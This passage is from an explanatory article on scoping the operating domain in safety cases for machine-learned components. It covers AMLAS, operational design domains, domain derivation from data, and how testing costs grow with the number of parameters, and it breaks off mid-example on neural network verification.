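# Scoping the operating domain in safety cases for machine-learned components

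## What a safety case claims about a learned component

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given operating environment. This wording follows a common definition that *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) adopted for systems that contain machine learning. Standards and regulations require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control, among other industries. The use and environment matter because nobody can show that a sign detector or a braking system is safe everywhere and for everything, so developers have to state where and for what use they claim it is safe.

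A growing number of these systems contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A typical example is a camera-based road sign detector in a self-driving car. The range of operating conditions that developers choose for the component largely determines how much evidence they must produce, and sometimes whether they can finish the safety case.

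### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers usually build the case from three kinds of element. In the terms of Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts (a test report, for instance), and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. An invented example:

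- Claim: on British roads in daylight, the detector finds any stop sign within 80 metres in at least 95% of video frames.
- Argument: the test images resemble what the camera will meet on those roads in daylight, so the detection rate on the images is a fair estimate of the rate in use.
- Evidence: on 20,000 images that the developers kept out of training, the detector found the sign in 97%.

The weak point here is the argument. Even if the 97% is accurate, the claim may be false because the images came from sunnier or tidier roads than those the claim covers.

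A real safety case repeats this pattern many times. Its writers split a top claim into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram with separate boxes for the context and assumptions of each claim. These boxes are part of the argument's logic. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the arguments "only hold when these contexts also hold".

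### What changes when the component is learned

In aerospace, rail or nuclear power, designers write precise specifications, analyse the known ways parts fail, and check the finished system against fixed requirements. The same inputs produce the same outputs. Lee and colleagues observe that once the system has passed, the justification largely stands until the next design change.

Developers of a learned component collect example inputs x, such as images, pair each with a label y, and assume that some unknown function f links the two. Training then searches for a function h that approximates f. No document defines f, so no one can check h against it. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) concludes that the data are in effect the specification, and that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera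 image and laser scanner reading. A single high-definition video frame consists of about 6.2 million numbers.

Neither ordinary software nor a learned component can be tested on every possible input. With ordinary software, a reviewer can compare the program with its specification and reason about the untested inputs. Reviewers mostly can't do this for a learned component, so the safety case has to assume smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms inherently have difficulty meeting this assumption.

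The requirements therefore take the form of limits on the component's behaviour. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a complete list of correct outputs infeasible for all but the most trivial applications. He shows that a phrase like "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves a lot to specify. Developers must decide what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or obstructed a pedestrian the component must still detect, and how many consecutive misses the rest of the system can tolerate before it does something dangerous.

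### The claim is a conditional

Burton writes the resulting claim as a contract between the component and its surroundings:

For every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, M(i) is the output for input i, A is a set of assumptions about the operating conditions and the surrounding system, and G is the guarantee. For example, G might be that a stop sign in the picture appears in the output. In words, whenever an input meets the assumptions, the output meets the guarantee.

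The domain is the premise, on the left of the arrow, and a conditional is true whenever its premise is false. If A excludes snow, a detector that misses every sign in snow still satisfies the contract. The safety case can be sound in every step and still give no assurance about driving in snow. If no input ever meets A, the claim is true of any component. A reader therefore cannot judge the strength of the claim from G alone. Burton adds that the developers must also argue that the assumptions are valid and stay valid during operation, and testing inside A cannot establish this.

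For realistic systems nobody can prove the contract over all inputs. Developers infer it from samples, and they settle for a weaker, statistical version, which Burton bases on a road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448:

P(G holds | A holds) ≥ AC

AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability that the component meets its guarantee. Because this probability is conditional on A, changing A alone can change whether the component passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector fails on 1% of clear frames and 20% of foggy ones, and that one frame in ten is foggy. Overall, it fails on 2.9% of frames, so it does not pass if AC is 98%. If A excludes fog, the failure rate drops to 1% and the detector passes, even though the detector and the roads are the same.

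The statistical version also needs the probability that each input will occur in use. Burton doubts that anyone can characterise these probabilities perfectly for something as complex as automated driving, and he treats every failure rate measured there as an approximation.

### Environment, operating domain, component domain

For vehicles, developers usually write the environmental part of A as an operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from driving automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), known as J3016, defines it as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is meant to function. The first edition, from January 2014, had relied more on "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The revision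 replaced many of those uses with ODD and broadened the idea to include geography, weather, speed and time of day. The British standard *Operational design domain (ODD)* (BSI, 2023) adopted a later version of the definition, citing J3016. Developers of ships, trains and farm robots now also use the term.

J3016 is meant to be a descriptive classification, and it uses the ODD to help distinguish levels of automation. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within a limited domain, while a Level 5 vehicle does so wherever a human driver could. Safety engineers have since used the ODD as a premise on which a safety argument depends.

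Three terms are easy to confuse. The operating environment is everything the system may meet, whether or not anyone has written it down. The operating domain, whose standard name is the operational design domain (ODD), is the declared set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. The component domain is the part of the operating domain that the designers allocate to the learned component.

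SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle whose operating domain is limited to a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The vehicle's operating environment also includes the evening when a delivery runs late and the puddle that hides a kerb. The domain of its sign detector would include the distance to the sign, the angle of the sun and dirt on the sign, but could leave out tyre grip, which matters to the brakes. The component's domain also depends on the design of the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a second, conventional component doing the same job can reduce what the learned one has to guarantee.

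The declared domain does not exactly describe the conditions a vehicle meets. Conditions can change briefly without taking the vehicle outside its domain. SAE International gives the example of a highway feature that requires visible lane lines but can handle a short stretch where they have faded. The National Academies also warn that in open settings such as public roads, unfamiliar objects and vehicles will appear even when every declared condition holds.

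### Where the domain enters: the six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety case alongside the component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a stop-sign detector.

| Stage | Work on the stop-sign detector | Role of the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Engineers allocate safety requirements to the detector, such as correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres | A written description of the environment becomes context for the top claim |
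| 2. Requirements | They translate these into a measurable score for the model, one that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position | The score must hold over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign |
| 3. Data | They collect and label images for development, internal testing and verification | The images must represent each viable combination of those ranges |
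| 4. Learning | They train many candidate models and select one | No new role; the domain acts through the data |
| 5. Verification | They test the model on images that its developers have not seen and, where possible, prove properties of it | Extra images cover the extremes of the ranges and known hard combinations |
| 6. Deployment | They install the model in the vehicle and test the integration | Monitors, which judge during operation whether conditions are still inside the domain, must match the description |

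The domain enters at the first stage, and four of the five later stages use it directly, so an error in defining it carries into them. In the example, the available images came from Germany but the car was to drive in Britain, so the developers had to remove signs that do not occur on British roads. There were also too few images with heavy rain, so they had to add synthetic ones. They could see both problems only because someone had written down "UK roads" and "rain: high" beforehand.

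AMLAS specifies where the domain belongs in the argument but gives less help with describing it. Paterson and colleagues call a complete description of an open environment particularly challenging, and they say that how to assure its completeness is still being researched. The stop-sign detector is also a teaching example with illustrative figures. Real applications include an emergency braking system, a wildfire alert system and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. In the sepsis project, the first two stages were a significant challenge because the clinical setting was so complex and uncertain. The method is primarily for components that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and its developers leave large language models out of its scope.

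### Three costs, and the trade-off

A safety case is tractable when its developers have the resources to produce the evidence it requires and a reviewer has the resources to check its argument. This depends on three separate resource requirements.

One difficulty is the number of tests required. The six features in the stop-sign example have three or four values each, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. Producing one image for each combination would be easy, but estimating each failure rate reliably would take far more tests. A lower target rate would take more still, because it requires a more precise estimate. Paterson and colleagues think complete coverage is unlikely for most real-world systems.

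A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, which no test can do, but the available techniques mostly cover small neighbourhoods of inputs. The York example uses a tool that can prove that no misclassification occurs below a certain fog level, but only for the particular images in the verification set, not for all foggy roads. Even these limited proofs need heavy computation, and Paterson and colleagues report that such techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use. The National Academies agree and conclude that verification has to fall back on testing.

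The remaining burden falls on the reviewer, who has to follow the argument. The safety case must justify each feature in the domain and its range, and give a reason to think that the list omits nothing important. These justifications can add up quickly. The designers of the York diagrams acknowledge that each item of context may need its own supporting argument, and they leave those arguments out to keep the diagrams clear.

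Saving money or effort in one part of a safety case can add work in another. For example, synthetic images make tests cheaper, but the safety case then also needs an argument that the synthetic rain resembles real rain closely enough.

All three burdens tend to rise as the domain widens. A narrower domain needs less evidence and is easier to analyse, but it leaves out conditions the system will meet in real use. Burton expects that for many applications a convincing argument may be impossible unless the developers restrict the operating scenarios or accept that the function will be unavailable some of the time. If the stop-sign detector has to work only without rain and fog, the 1,728 combinations shrink to 108. But rain and fog will still occur, and the car needs some way to recognise them. The National Academies caution that if the car relies on a camera and another learned component for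 this, that component will also make errors, which can threaten the safety of the system.

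## Turning an operating environment into a list of parameters

Engineers describe an operating environment as a list of parameters, which are named quantities that each have a range of values, such as rainfall from 0 to 50 millimetres per hour or speed from 0 to 70 miles per hour. The description also needs the relations between parameters, because ranges alone allow impossible combinations. For example, a car can travel at 70 miles per hour and can turn in a circle 11 metres wide, but it cannot do both at once.

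Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of the domain, and the relations its ontology. In their notation, n parameters span a space X with n dimensions, and one concrete operating condition is a point in that space. Each relation Rᵢ is the set of points in X that satisfy it, and the domain consists of the points that satisfy every relation:

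domain = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rᵣ

One test case has two parameters, each ranging from −5 to 5, and a single relation between them, x₂ ≥ x₁ − 3. The ranges define a square, and the relation excludes one corner, about a quarter of its area. The point (4, −4) is in that corner, so it is outside the domain even though both values are in range.

The range of each parameter is often easy to state. But Christensen and colleagues consider some of the relations between parameters almost impossible to define beforehand, for example when they depend on a process as complex as the weather.

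Aviation engineers typically sort parameters into three groups, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023). Environmental parameters describe what is outside the aircraft, such as air temperature, wind and dust, or brightness and blur for a camera. Operational parameters, such as altitude, speed and roll angle, describe the aircraft itself. System health parameters specify whether the function must still work with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Where it matters, engineers also describe how often the values occur.

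### Standard lists for road vehicles

Developers of road vehicles can start from an international standard, ISO 34503. ISO (2023) published the first edition in August 2023 and lists no later one. The standard sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for the format for defining a domain with it. It applies mainly to Level 4 and Level 3 vehicles. At Level 3, the system drives but a person must take over on request. The standard does not cover how to test or monitor the listed attributes.

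ISO 34503 drew on an earlier British specification, PAS 1883. BSI's revised version, *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is guidance on how to apply ISO 34503. It has more examples and omits the content that ISO 34503 replaced.

OpenODD is a companion format for computers. ASAM (2025), an industry association that writes standards for vehicle development and simulation, released version 1.0.0, still the current version, on 3 April 2025. ASAM intends ISO 34503 for human readers and OpenODD mainly for simulators and other software. Developers can write a domain as a spreadsheet or in a structured text format, with rules that include or exclude particular conditions, and convert one form into another. At ASAM's technical seminar in 2026, a Volkswagen manager outlined OpenODD's implementation at MOIA America, the group's autonomous driving affiliate, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

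Developers who work from a shared list of attributes are less likely to forget one, such as rain or road type, and two organisations that use the same list can compare their domains. Developers cannot tell from the list which attributes change a particular lane detector's errors.

### From the aircraft to the component to the model

Aviation engineers have long written the operating domain into the requirements for an aircraft and divided it among the subsystems. Kaakai and colleagues extend this practice to machine learning. In their scheme, a learned component (called an "ML constituent" in aviation guidance) contains one or more trained models and the conventional software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. The aircraft, the component and the model each have a domain. The model's domain may be the same as the component's, but in practice it is often smaller.

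In draft guidance excerpted by Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency tells applicants to trace the parameters of the component's domain to those of the wider domain where a link exists.

The worked example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and Mach numbers at which an aircraft must function. (The Mach number is airspeed divided by the local speed of sound.) Suppose a learned component has a job only during takeoff. Its developers specify this domain:

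- 0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4
- −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

Heavy aircraft, such as freighters, can often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the developers meant to exclude freighters, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in operation, when the component is used at speeds of up to, say, Mach 0.5.

The developers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level to train a model, so they restrict the model to altitudes of 0 ft and above. The component must still handle takeoffs below sea level, so another part of the system has to recognise them and pass them to an alternative function instead of the model.

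The function now has three domains: the one the model can handle, the one the developers specified for the component, and the one the component encounters in service. A safety case that refers only to "the takeoff envelope" does not specify which one it covers. The reasons for the limits also differ. The developers raised the minimum altitude to sea level because they lacked data, not because anyone had found that takeoffs below sea level were more dangerous or that aircraft never needed to make them.

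### Kinds of data around a domain

Once the domain is defined, Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a component can receive by where each point lies relative to it. The examples below use the model's domain, Mach 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 15,000 ft.

| Category | Meaning | Example at takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain, and correct | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at an extreme of its range | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
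| Corner case | Several parameters at their extremes at once; feasible if the combination belongs to the domain, infeasible if not | Feasible: Mach 0.4 at 0 ft. Infeasible: Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there is no runway |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the domain only because of an error in handling the data | The same outlier after a scaling error has turned 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft |
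| Novelty | Inside the domain by the listed parameters, but outside it if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in air warmer than the training data came from |

(Their written definition of a corner case requires only "at least one" extreme value, which would take in every edge case. Their examples and a later passage make it clear that they mean two or more.)

A point can fall into different categories at different levels. A takeoff at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component. Outliers can also reveal mistakes in the domain. The freighter at Mach 0.45 is an outlier under the specification, but the component ought to handle it. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want developers to analyse outliers found in service and update the domain where necessary.

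Some of these categories are much easier to detect than others. A monitor can catch an outlier by comparing altitude and speed with their limits. An inlier is harder to catch because the corrupted value looks normal, but a second, independent measurement of altitude may reveal it. With novelty, every measurement is correct and every listed parameter is in range, so neither check detects it.

### What a missing parameter does to the argument

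The novelty in the example arises because the developers described the domain only by altitude and Mach number. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day than on a cold one. A model trained on flights in cool air responds to the readings as if the air were still cool. In the example, it treats Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft as if it were Mach 0.225. These figures are schematic, since temperature alone would have to rise by about 200 °C to shift a reading that far, and a rise of 20 °C would change Mach 0.30 only to about 0.29. But the mechanism is real, and it applies to any condition that changes the right answer but isn't on the list.

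The guarantee in Burton's contract applies only to inputs that meet the assumptions A. If the developers delete "air temperature below 15 °C" from A, more inputs meet the assumptions, so the claim covers more inputs with the same evidence. A shorter list therefore makes the safety case's argument easier to complete, but it also broadens the claim, and the broader claim can be false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that developers divide Mach number and altitude into three ranges each, giving nine combinations. They test all nine in winter, find that the component fails 0.1% of the time, and complete the safety case. If the component fails 5% of the time in hot air, that safety case is wrong, but a reviewer would see tests for every combination and no gap. Adding temperature, also divided into three ranges, would give 27 combinations, 18 of them without data, so the developers could not yet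 complete the safety case.

The developers could test in hot air, or they could keep temperature on the parameter list and give it a narrow range. Narrowing the range has the same drawback as excluding rain and fog from the stop-sign detector's domain.

Christensen and colleagues give a formal definition of similar domains, but it cannot justify dropping a parameter from a safety case. They define two domains as similar if they generate the same set of outputs, ignoring negligible sets of inputs. For example, a domain of two non-negative numbers with a sum of at most 2 is similar to a domain of one number between 0 and 2 if the function adds the two numbers in the first case and returns the single number in the second, because both produce every value from 0 to 2. They deliberately ignore what the parameters mean, how often each output occurs and how dangerous an error would be.

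Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect novelty, because developers who could detect it during operation would already have put the relevant feature on the list. This seems too generous to developers. A parameter can be easy to measure, as outside air temperature is on airliners, and still be missing because nobody thought it mattered to the component. Sometimes an output outside the model's permitted range reveals the omission. Otherwise developers have to find the missing parameter through testing, validation of the domain, or data from service. In 2023 Kaakai and colleagues found no rigorous process for developing and validating such domains in the prevailing aviation standards. Their own scheme came from a joint industry committee, and they acknowledge that its validation rests largely on agreement within that committee and, eventually, on endorsement by regulators.

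### Working from hazards to parameters

Developers can also begin with the harm they want to prevent and work towards the conditions that could cause it. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, follow this route for a lane-centring function on a US highway. A camera feeds a learned lane detector, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The requirements run as follows:

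1. The car as a whole must stay within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
2. The perception system's error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames.
3. The lane detector must keep within limits on invented markings, missed markings and long runs of either.
4. The model must achieve a recall above 0.910 (the share of real markings that it finds) and a precision above 0.995 (the share of its detections that are real).

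Each number should follow from the one above it, and in most cases the reader can see how, but one step is weaker. Under the researchers' model of how errors build up over 143 frames, accuracy must be at least 0.973, yet they adopt a requirement of 0.889. They justify the difference by citing validation results and safeguards elsewhere in the vehicle, but quantify neither.

This chain produces limits on error, and it yields parameters only indirectly, through the failures it identifies. For instance, the detector must ignore markings shorter than 30 centimetres because debris and fragments of worn paint can look like lane markings, so debris and paint condition are obvious candidates for the list. Duration seems to matter too, given the limit of 143 frames. A shadow that hides a marking for one frame is harmless, but a long stretch of faded paint may not be.

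Shahbeigi and colleagues have machine learning engineers, safety engineers and domain specialists judge together which domain attributes affect the model. In their example, road surface quality does, but ambient temperature may not. Leaving out irrelevant attributes reduces the number of combinations. The team starts with a partial domain, such as a sunny highway, and varies one attribute at a time to create others, such as the same highway in rain. It then merges these partial domains until they cover everything relevant to the model. If a new attribute turns out to matter, the team has to revise both the domain and the requirements attached to it. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the details of specifying partial domains to later work, so the case study does not contain a finished list.

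Leaving out temperature caused the trouble in the flight envelope, yet here temperature is an example of a parameter that developers may be able to drop. Both judgements could be right, because the components do different things. But dropping an attribute amounts to claiming that it doesn't matter to the component, and someone should be able to challenge that claim, for instance by asking whether cold weather could mist the camera lens. Shahbeigi and colleagues keep excluded attributes in the domain description and tag them, so that a reviewer can see what the team left out.

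Choosing attributes only by their effect on the model can also leave out some that affect how dangerous an error is. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that the same missed marking can lead to very different hazards depending on traffic density and road type. Traffic density might hardly affect the detector's error rate but still determine whether an error kills someone, so the list also needs attributes drawn from the hazard analysis.

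### Drawing the domain around collected data

In all of these examples, experts define the domain. They can do this before any data exist, and they can include conditions that are rare or not yet recorded. They find it harder to state how a dozen parameters depend on each other. Data from real operation contain many of these relations, so Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the domain from such data.

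Their method needs records that belong in the domain and, if available, records that do not. It first merges repeated records, so that a condition does not gain weight just because someone measured it often. Each remaining record from inside the domain becomes an anchor point xᵢ. Around it the method places an affinity function, which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ) / wᵢₖ)²)

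Here k runs over the parameters and wᵢₖ is the width of the function in parameter k. The method then combines the contributions of all N anchors into one score between 0 and 1:

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two anchors each contribute 0.5 to a condition, its combined affinity is 0.75. The widths also come from the data. The largest permitted width is the median distance between neighbouring anchors multiplied by √(ln N), where N is the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors, that is about 2.6 times the median distance. Isolated anchors get narrower functions, so a single odd record does not add a large area to the domain.

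The method requires the affinity at each point known to lie outside the operating domain to stay below a limit that the developers set. If the affinity is too high at any of these points, the method takes the worst one, finds the anchor that contributes most to its affinity, narrows that anchor's function, and repeats. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends. The method gives no guarantee about dangerous conditions that are missing from the set of outside points.

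A condition counts as inside the domain if its affinity reaches a membership threshold. To set the threshold, the developers hold back some inside records and choose the largest share of inside conditions they will accept wrongly excluding. With 999 held-back records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the hundredth-lowest affinity among them. A future inside record then has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold, provided it comes from the same process as the held-back ones. This guarantee does not limit how many outside conditions the method wrongly admits.

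### How well the method recovers a known domain

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew, using 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5. They measured overlap as the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For a domain of two separate discs, the method's region had an overlap of 0.855 with the true domain, compared with 0.488 for the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the anchors. For a banana-shaped domain, the overlaps were 0.775 and 0.338. For a ring, they were about equal because the hole was small.

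Standard density estimates separated inside points from outside points slightly better than the researchers' method on these two-dimensional shapes, and the researchers do not claim greater accuracy. They emphasise that their method always gives the same result for the same records, whatever their order, which matters to a certifying authority.

With five parameters and a fixed threshold, the method admitted 86% of the test points outside the domain. Calibrating the threshold on held-back records largely corrected this. In a separate test on three domains, including the one with five parameters, the calibrated version excluded at least 93.6% of outside points.

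The aviation test used two simplified collision avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to climb or descend and one that advises them to turn. There were 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Each reference domain was the set of parameter ranges specified in earlier research. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method admitted belonged to the reference domain. However, neither reference domain includes relations between parameters, so the result gives little indication of whether the method can recover an ontology from flight data.

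A second test on the vertical system is more informative on that point. The researchers cut out a region where the two aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and at most eight seconds from closest approach. The convex hull wrongly admitted 55% of test points from this region, and the kernel method wrongly admitted 4.2%. When the kernel method also used records from the region as known outside points, its error rate fell to 0.55%.

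### Whether collected data can stand for the intended use

The method did much worse at including every condition that belonged in the domain. With the threshold set for a 10% loss, it left out 41% of those test conditions for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal system. The 10% limit applies to future records that resemble the collected ones, but many of the test conditions were drawn evenly from the whole specified domain. Christensen and colleagues explain that the recorded flights never visited large parts of that domain. So most of the omissions come from gaps in the data, which a better way of drawing boundaries would not fix.

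A domain drawn around collected data should not stand for the intended use. In the flight envelope, it would leave out takeoffs below sea level, even though aircraft may need to make them. The cut-out region in the collision avoidance test is a more serious example. The researchers removed those records on purpose, but near-collisions are rare in ordinary flight, so a data set could easily lack them by accident. The domain would then exclude the situations the system exists to handle. Christensen and colleagues note that a domain drawn this way can also include dangerous conditions if they occur in the records, because the method finds where data are dense and has no information about what is safe.

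AMLAS requires developers to show that their data represent the domain. If they derived the domain from the same data, the data will represent it almost by definition, and the check loses its value. In the York stop-sign example, the developers noticed the shortage of heavy rain only because they had included rain in the domain before they looked at the images.

A data-derived region is more useful as a description of where evidence exists. Comparing it with a domain that experts wrote from the intended use and its hazards shows which conditions still lack data, so developers can collect more or restrict the model. Christensen and colleagues present the data-derived region as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case and as support for expert judgement.

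Even in this role, the method can only use the parameters that someone recorded, and it may lose some of those. In the vertical collision avoidance data, the other aircraft's vertical speed was zero in every record. It could not help distinguish one condition from another, so the researchers removed it from the calculation. This was reasonable for their experiment, which also specified a vertical speed of zero for that aircraft. But a monitor built on the four remaining parameters would give the same affinity whether the other aircraft was level or climbing at 2,000 feet per minute. Unless something else checked that speed, the climbing aircraft would be what Kaakai and colleagues call a novelty.

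## How the cost of the argument grows with the number of parameters

Each additional parameter in the operating domain multiplies the number of combinations of values that a safety case must address. How much work this adds depends on the kind of evidence used.

### Counting the cells

A cell is one combination of value ranges, with one range for each parameter. If developers divide each of n parameters into k ranges, the number of cells is

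k × k × … × k = kⁿ

If developers divide each parameter into four ranges (for rain, these might be none, light, moderate and heavy), four parameters give 4⁴ = 256 cells and ten give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576, which is 4,096 times as many. If the parameters have different numbers of ranges, the number of cells is the product of those numbers. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) divides the five variables of an aircraft collision avoidance system into 9 to 100 ranges each, which gives 55,296,000 cells.

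Narrower ranges also add cells. With n parameters, halving the width of every range multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, which is 16 for four parameters and 1,024 for ten. But with wide ranges, one cell can contain both conditions where the component works and conditions where it fails. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat the choice of width as a balance between missing a dangerous region and having too many cells to analyse.

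The amount a reviewer must read grows more slowly than the number of tests. Going from four parameters to ten raises the number of ranges to justify from 4 to 10, and the number of pairs to check for dependence from 6 to 45. However, no reviewer can look through a million test results, so the safety case also needs an argument that the software that ran and summarised the tests worked correctly.

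Running one test in each cell would take 256 or 1,048,576 tests. This is feasible in simulation, but a single test per cell is weak evidence. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once one recorded scenario falls inside it, and they stress that this shows only that someone tested the region, not that the component behaves correctly there. If a component fails 10% of the time in some cell, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the failure.

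### Testing each cell

To bound a failure rate, developers need repeated tests. Suppose the component fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The probability that it passes N tests in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. Developers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p need enough tests that a component with a rate of p or higher would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

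(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 this gives 2,995 tests without a failure. When p is small, N is roughly 3/p, so a target rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many tests.

The tests must be independent, and conditions must appear in them as often as they do in use. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds, but frames of the same sign on the same road are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer independent tests. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes the operational profile (the probability of each condition occurring in use) in its reliability model, because the reliability of software depends on how people use it.

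Bounding the average failure rate over the whole domain takes 2,995 tests regardless of the number of parameters, but an individual cell can have a much higher rate than the average. If every cell needs its own bound, the number of tests required is 2,995 times the number of cells. Four parameters then require 766,720 tests, and ten require about 3.1 billion.

These figures give 95% confidence in each cell separately. Whether developers need more tests to be 95% confident about all cells jointly depends on what they do when a cell fails. If they accept the domain only when every cell passes, they need no more. If the claim is false, at least one cell has a rate of 0.001 or higher, and that cell has at most a 5% chance of passing.

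But developers may prefer to keep the cells that pass and remove the others from the domain. Some bad cells will then stay in by luck. If 100 of the 256 cells have a failure rate of exactly 0.001, about five of them will pass. One way to be 95% confident that no bad cell remains is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the cells. With C cells, the number of tests in each becomes

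N ≥ ln(0.05 / C) / ln(1 − p)

| Domain and confidence | Tests per cell | Total tests | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parameters, each cell separately | 2,995 | 766,720 | 9 days |
| 4 parameters, all cells jointly | 8,537 | 2,185,472 | 25 days |
| 10 parameters, each cell separately | 2,995 | 3.1 billion | 100 years |
| 10 parameters, all cells jointly | 16,851 | 17.7 billion | 560 years |

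Requiring joint confidence across all cells multiplies the number of tests by about 2.9 for four parameters and 5.6 for ten. This increase is modest because the tests per cell grow with the logarithm of the number of cells. Most of the testing is due to the number of cells.

The component's true failure rate must also be far lower than the bound the tests are meant to demonstrate. To have a 90% chance of passing all 766,720 tests, the component needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 7 million. With ten parameters, it needs about 1 in 30 billion. Developers can relax this requirement by planning from the start to allow one failure per cell. They then need about 4,740 tests in each cell instead of 2,995, but with four parameters, a component with a true failure rate of about 1 in 160,000 would probably pass. If they instead retrain the component after a failure, the earlier test results no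 longer directly apply, because the retrained component is a different one.

### Using continuity between tested points

The statistical bound assumes nothing about how similar the outputs are at neighbouring points. If the developers know that the output changes gradually, one test per cell can be enough.

Suppose each parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and changing each parameter by at most d changes the output by at most L × d. Suppose also that the output at each tested point is at least m away from the safety limit. Any two points in a cell of width m/L differ by at most m/L in each parameter, so their outputs differ by at most L × m/L = m. One test with a margin of at least m therefore shows that every point in the cell is safe.

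This requires L/m ranges for each parameter, which gives (L/m)ⁿ cells. If L is 2 and m is 0.5, each cell is 0.25 wide, and the number of tests is again 256 for four parameters and 1,048,576 for ten. The statistical bound requires 2,995 times as many tests, and its conclusion is weaker because it doesn't cover every point. But the number of tests still grows exponentially with n.

A test at the centre of a cell covers a distance of m/L in both directions, so the cells can be twice as wide, and the numbers of tests drop to 16 and 1,024. No other arrangement needs fewer tests with the same L and a margin of m at each test. Each test covers a cube with a volume of (2m/L)ⁿ, so covering the domain takes at least (L/2m)ⁿ tests.

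The greater difficulty is finding a useful L, known as a Lipschitz constant. For a neural network, developers can calculate a safe upper limit on L by multiplying together the largest amplification in each layer. For example, if a network has seven layers and each can at most triple a difference between two inputs, the limit is 3⁷ = 2,187. The true L may be far lower, perhaps 2, because reaching the limit would require the same small change to be the worst case for every layer. But with L = 2,187 and m = 0.5, even four parameters would need about 370 trillion cells of width m/L.

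Estimating L from tests has the opposite problem. The steepest change the developers observe is only a lower limit, since a steeper one may lie between the points they tested. Using it in the safety case would assume that the untested regions resemble the tested ones, which is what the argument was supposed to show. The true L can also be large, because neural networks sometimes give wrong answers after very slight changes to an input. Dong and colleagues describe research that estimates a local constant around a particular input. This prevents one steep region from determining the cell width everywhere, but the developers then need a constant for each region.

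The parameters must also completely determine the component's input. This is true for a controller that receives altitude and speed as numbers, but not for a camera, which can produce countless different images at the same level of rain.

### Proving a property over a box of inputs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. The region is usually a box, meaning a range for each input variable. The verifier calculates limits on each layer's output from the limits on the previous layer, then checks whether the limits on the final output guarantee the property.

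Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace a negative result with zero. This operation is called ReLU, and ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

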